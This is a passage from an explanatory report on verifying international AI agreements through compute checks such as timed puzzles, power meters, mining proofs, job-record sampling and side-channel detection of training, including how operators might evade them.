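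### "These chips are unused"

Challenges fit this claim best because the chips have no permitted job that the puzzles could disrupt. The verifier can limit spare computation by sending back-to-back matrix puzzles to every GPU at once, or limit spare memory by filling nearly all the memory and probing it at random. Sending short matrix puzzles at random moments to chips whose memory is nearly full would test both and use much less electricity than continuous puzzles. The verifier would still need to count the chips and control the network connections through which an operator could get help with the challenges.

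A power meter may be a cheaper way to check the same claim. If a trusted meter shows an H100 drawing only 72 W for a month, the level Vadari measured with no program open, very little energy was available for hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues' analysis of how much computation a power meter can miss supports this. Hidden work can go undetected when inspectors are uncertain how much energy the declared work needed, but an unused chip has no declared work, so the only uncertainty left is about its idle power. Inspectors would also have to look for unmetered cables and backup generators, as Baker and colleagues point out.

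### "These chips are mining cryptocurrency"

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose proof-of-work as a check on declared mining and estimate that it could be ready in under a year. Mining already produces solutions that anyone can check, so without adding any work, the verifier can count them and compare the total with what the declared chips should produce.

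At the rate Basu measured on Pearl, 1,000 RTX 3090s would submit about 600,000 shares a day, and chance would typically change that total by only about 0.1%. The rate the verifier should expect is much less certain, because it depends on the mining software. If the verifier bases it on Basu's program, an operator who runs the faster alpha-miner can match the expected total and keep 13% of the chips' capacity for other work.

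What a verifier can conclude also depends on the cryptocurrency. With Bitcoin, an operator could present the output of one purpose-built mining machine as the work of a whole GPU cluster. A coin that GPUs mine more efficiently than other hardware avoids this problem, but the operator could still pay outside miners for their solutions. With Pearl, the mining itself may be AI work, so showing that every solution came from the declared chips wouldn't rule out training.

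Mining a hash-based coin leaves the tensor cores almost unused, and often most of the memory as well. The residency test suits this case because it can fill the memory that mining doesn't need. If mining uses 5 GB of an 80 GB card, the verifier could fill another 70 GB with little effect on mining, leaving almost no room for a hidden model.

Most other non-AI work, such as a climate simulation, produces no built-in proof. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could move such work to chips unsuited to AI, or that the verifier could inspect the code or develop a check for that kind of job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor that would issue a receipt for each job. An operator could combine a month's receipts to show that a set of chips did no AI work, and the processor could confirm that chips were idle or offline. Unlike a timed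 puzzle, this approach requires new hardware.

### "These chips serve only an approved model"

None of the four challenges can show which model a chip ran. If serving the approved model takes 60% of a chip, the verifier could fill the other 40% with matrix puzzles and confirm that at most 60% went to anything other than the puzzles. The operator could still use that 60% for training. To check what the chip did, the verifier has to record a sample of inputs and outputs and recompute the outputs with the approved model.

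The network limits that Scher and Thiergart propose would also help. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 GPUs, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The slow links could carry text, but not the gradients that chips exchange when they train a model together. Enforcing these limits requires networking equipment, cameras and inspections, but no access to the operator's code. The limits would hamper services that send images or video, and better methods of training over slow links could defeat them. An operator could also train within one group, though 128 H100s running at top speed would need about 230 days to train a model like PaLM.

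Even if the chips ran only the approved model, the operator might have used it for something the agreement forbids, such as a covert influence campaign. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya calls this the hardest violation to defend against. Timing can't reveal it, because a forbidden prompt takes as long to answer as a permitted one of the same length.

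### Adding up the chip-hours

An operator with many chips will usually make several of these claims at once. Compute accounting combines them by adding up the verified uses and comparing the total with what the chips could have done. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, the operator keeps a register of jobs, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

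For example, 1,000 H100s provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the verifier confirms 500,000 hours of inference by recomputing samples, and matrix puzzles account for another 150,000 hours when the chips had no other job. The remaining 70,000 hours are about a tenth of what training a model like PaLM would take with the chips at top speed. But if 70,000 hours went unexplained every month, they would add up to enough for that training in ten or eleven months. An agreement would therefore have to limit the total unexplained hours over its whole duration.

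Idle hours are hard to verify because they leave no output to recompute. The chips can spend those hours solving a matrix puzzle, which the verifier can check, though a power meter might account for the same hours with less electricity.

Busy hours are harder to convert into operations. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers often repeat some calculations during training because storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. A run declared at 10^25 operations may therefore take 1.5 × 10^25. An operator who only pretended to repeat calculations could use the difference for something else, and that difference is half the threshold for the EU's extra duties. Reserving memory for a residency test would make the problem worse, since an operator with less memory has more reason to repeat calculations.

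Baker and colleagues discuss using power meters to count active chip-hours and assuming that declared jobs ran efficiently. Suppose the verifier assumes that chips average 50% of their top speed, so a declared job should take 1 million chip-hours. An operator who reaches 60% finishes in 833,000 and can use the remaining 167,000 for undeclared work. An honest operator who reaches only 40% needs 1.25 million and can't explain the extra 250,000. Baker and colleagues propose setting the assumed speed near the best achievable in practice and helping honest operators reach it.

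The verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from the energy used. Kimpson and colleagues used measurements on A100s to calculate how much hidden computation this would miss. In the worst case, the verifier couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do in the whole period in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones. A disguise that kept the total energy unchanged hid work equal to at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity in the declared format. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, which let the verifier rerun the declared work under known conditions, the limit on hidden work fell to 0.059 of that capacity.

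All these figures assume that the declared work took place. A power meter can't confirm that, but a challenge can if the declared work is the challenge itself. The formula for spare capacity then limits the time left over, though an operator can do more operations in that time by using a faster number format. For example, if matrix puzzles in 16-bit numbers verifiably fill 80% of an A100's time, the operator could use the remaining 20% to do at most 40% as many 8-bit operations as the chip could do 16-bit operations in the whole period, because its peak rate is twice as high for 8-bit operations.

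Cankaya doubts that totals are enough, however accurate they are. Neither the number of operations nor the share spent on training can show whether an operator ran only approved models. The system in the working paper records individual jobs instead:

1. Network taps record the data moving into and out of the servers.
2. The operator keeps the records, and the verifier receives only their hashes, so the operator can't alter a record later without detection.
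3. The verifier picks records at random, and isolated computers check them by recomputing the work.
4. Only a result in an agreed format leaves the site, which protects the operator's models and customers.

If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 500 will include at least one of them 99.3% of the time. Memory wipes would help against jobs missing from the records.

Cankaya also warns that a verifier can't tell from a failed check whether the cause was cheating or a fault, so an operator might pass off cheating as a fault. This is a particular problem for late answers, which can have many innocent causes.

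Current proposals make little use of timed puzzles, apart from declared mining. Baker and colleagues base their plan on six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals for international agreements and did not give timed puzzles their own category.

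### Why not switch the chips off?

If chips are supposed to be idle, the operator could unplug them. Scher and Thiergart think a verifier could confirm this within a year by checking the site's power draw and backup generators, perhaps with thermal cameras. If an agreement allows only one fixed model, the parties could put the GPUs in a neutral country and have technicians from both sides set up each server together. Either arrangement is much simpler than timed puzzles.

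The usual reply is that states will want to keep using their chips. Scher and Thiergart reserve shutdowns for emergencies and transitions, because AI may be creating great economic value or running critical services. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as a last resort, and argue that governments are more likely to accept an agreement that lets permitted work continue. Joint installation would work for one model that rarely changes, but not for a company that updates dozens of secret models every week.

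This is a good argument for checking what chips do, but a weaker argument for using timed puzzles. Running puzzles continuously takes capacity away from permitted work, and it can't show that the work was permitted. The puzzles are most useful on idle chips, but unplugging also works best on idle chips.

A verifier can send puzzles without entering the building. But without inspections or trusted equipment on site, the verifier can't rule out that other hardware nearby is solving them, and inspectors with enough access to rule this out could usually disconnect the GPUs instead. Puzzles are therefore useful in narrower cases, such as when chips must be ready to resume work within minutes, or during a transition period before inspectors arrive.

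### Watching without adding work

Several recent methods are designed to recognise training from its physical effects, and they take no computing capacity from the operator. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They recorded 17 language models during training and inference, along with 25 non-AI jobs. Training stood out mainly because of the optimiser update, the step that changes the model's weights, which mostly moves data and so makes the chip's power dip briefly. Their classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, and they tested it on language models that weren't in its training data.

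Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on nine of the GPU's own counters, then played both attacker and defender over five rounds. They tried 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and retrained the classifier after each round. The disguises that were hardest to detect came in the last round, when the attacker could examine the classifier's internals.

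In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) modelled a power meter on the supply of a whole data centre. When many GPUs train one model together, they all compute and then all exchange data, so the site's power rises and falls about once a second. The frequency of this cycle drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Their program therefore searches for a frequency that changes gradually.

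| | Probe on one GPU | On-chip counters | Data-centre meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings per second | 10 million | 1 | At least 2 |
| Test data | 930 five-second recordings, plus 680 of disguised training | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | Simulated power traces |
| Main result | 97% accuracy | 98.2% accuracy | At least 96% of training detected in five minutes, with 1% false alarms |
| Training detected under the hardest disguise | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule | 43–87% | 27% of five-minute periods, but 87% of runs within a day |

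Disguising training makes it take longer or need more computation. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28–69%, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. The disguises that worked best against the data-centre meter varied the amount of work in each training step. Kimpson and colleagues found that these needed 93–267% more computation to reach the same result, but they measured this on a very small model.

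The results for the data-centre meter need the most caution, because the power traces were modelled, not measured at a real site. Regular batches of permitted inference could also produce a rhythm like that of training, and an operator could hide the training rhythm by using batteries to smooth the power draw. The method detects chips that train in step, so it could miss a training run in which they don't.

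Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single card, and their method requires physical access to the hardware and probably constant on-site monitoring. The counters cover more kinds of GPU, but an operator can falsify them. They also raise many false alarms. About 3% of the 30-second periods without training looked like training, so among 1,000 GPUs doing only permitted work, about 30 would look suspicious at any moment.

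These methods can recognise training, but a rhythm in the power supply doesn't reveal how much computation the training involved. A challenge limits that amount, because a prompt answer restricts the time available for any other job. Challenges also don't depend on the chip's counters. Rahman and Tajdari call the two approaches complementary, because timing can still be informative when an operator has tampered with the readings.

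Power readings can reveal GPU activity between challenges. An operator who pauses a hidden training run whenever a puzzle arrives can answer every puzzle on time, but a meter would record the run's power pattern stopping and restarting. Meters on individual GPUs would also make it harder for an operator to send puzzles meant for chips that should be idle to other hardware. If the verifier sends short puzzles at random moments, each chip's power should jump when its puzzle arrives and drop when it finishes. An operator who sent the puzzles elsewhere would have to run other work on the idle chips at the same moments to imitate those jumps.

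Continuous puzzles are harder to combine with a power meter, because they keep the chips busy while a training run exchanges data, which fills in the dips in power that reveal training. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, raising the power during those pauses didn't stop their program from detecting training, but they didn't test this with real puzzles.
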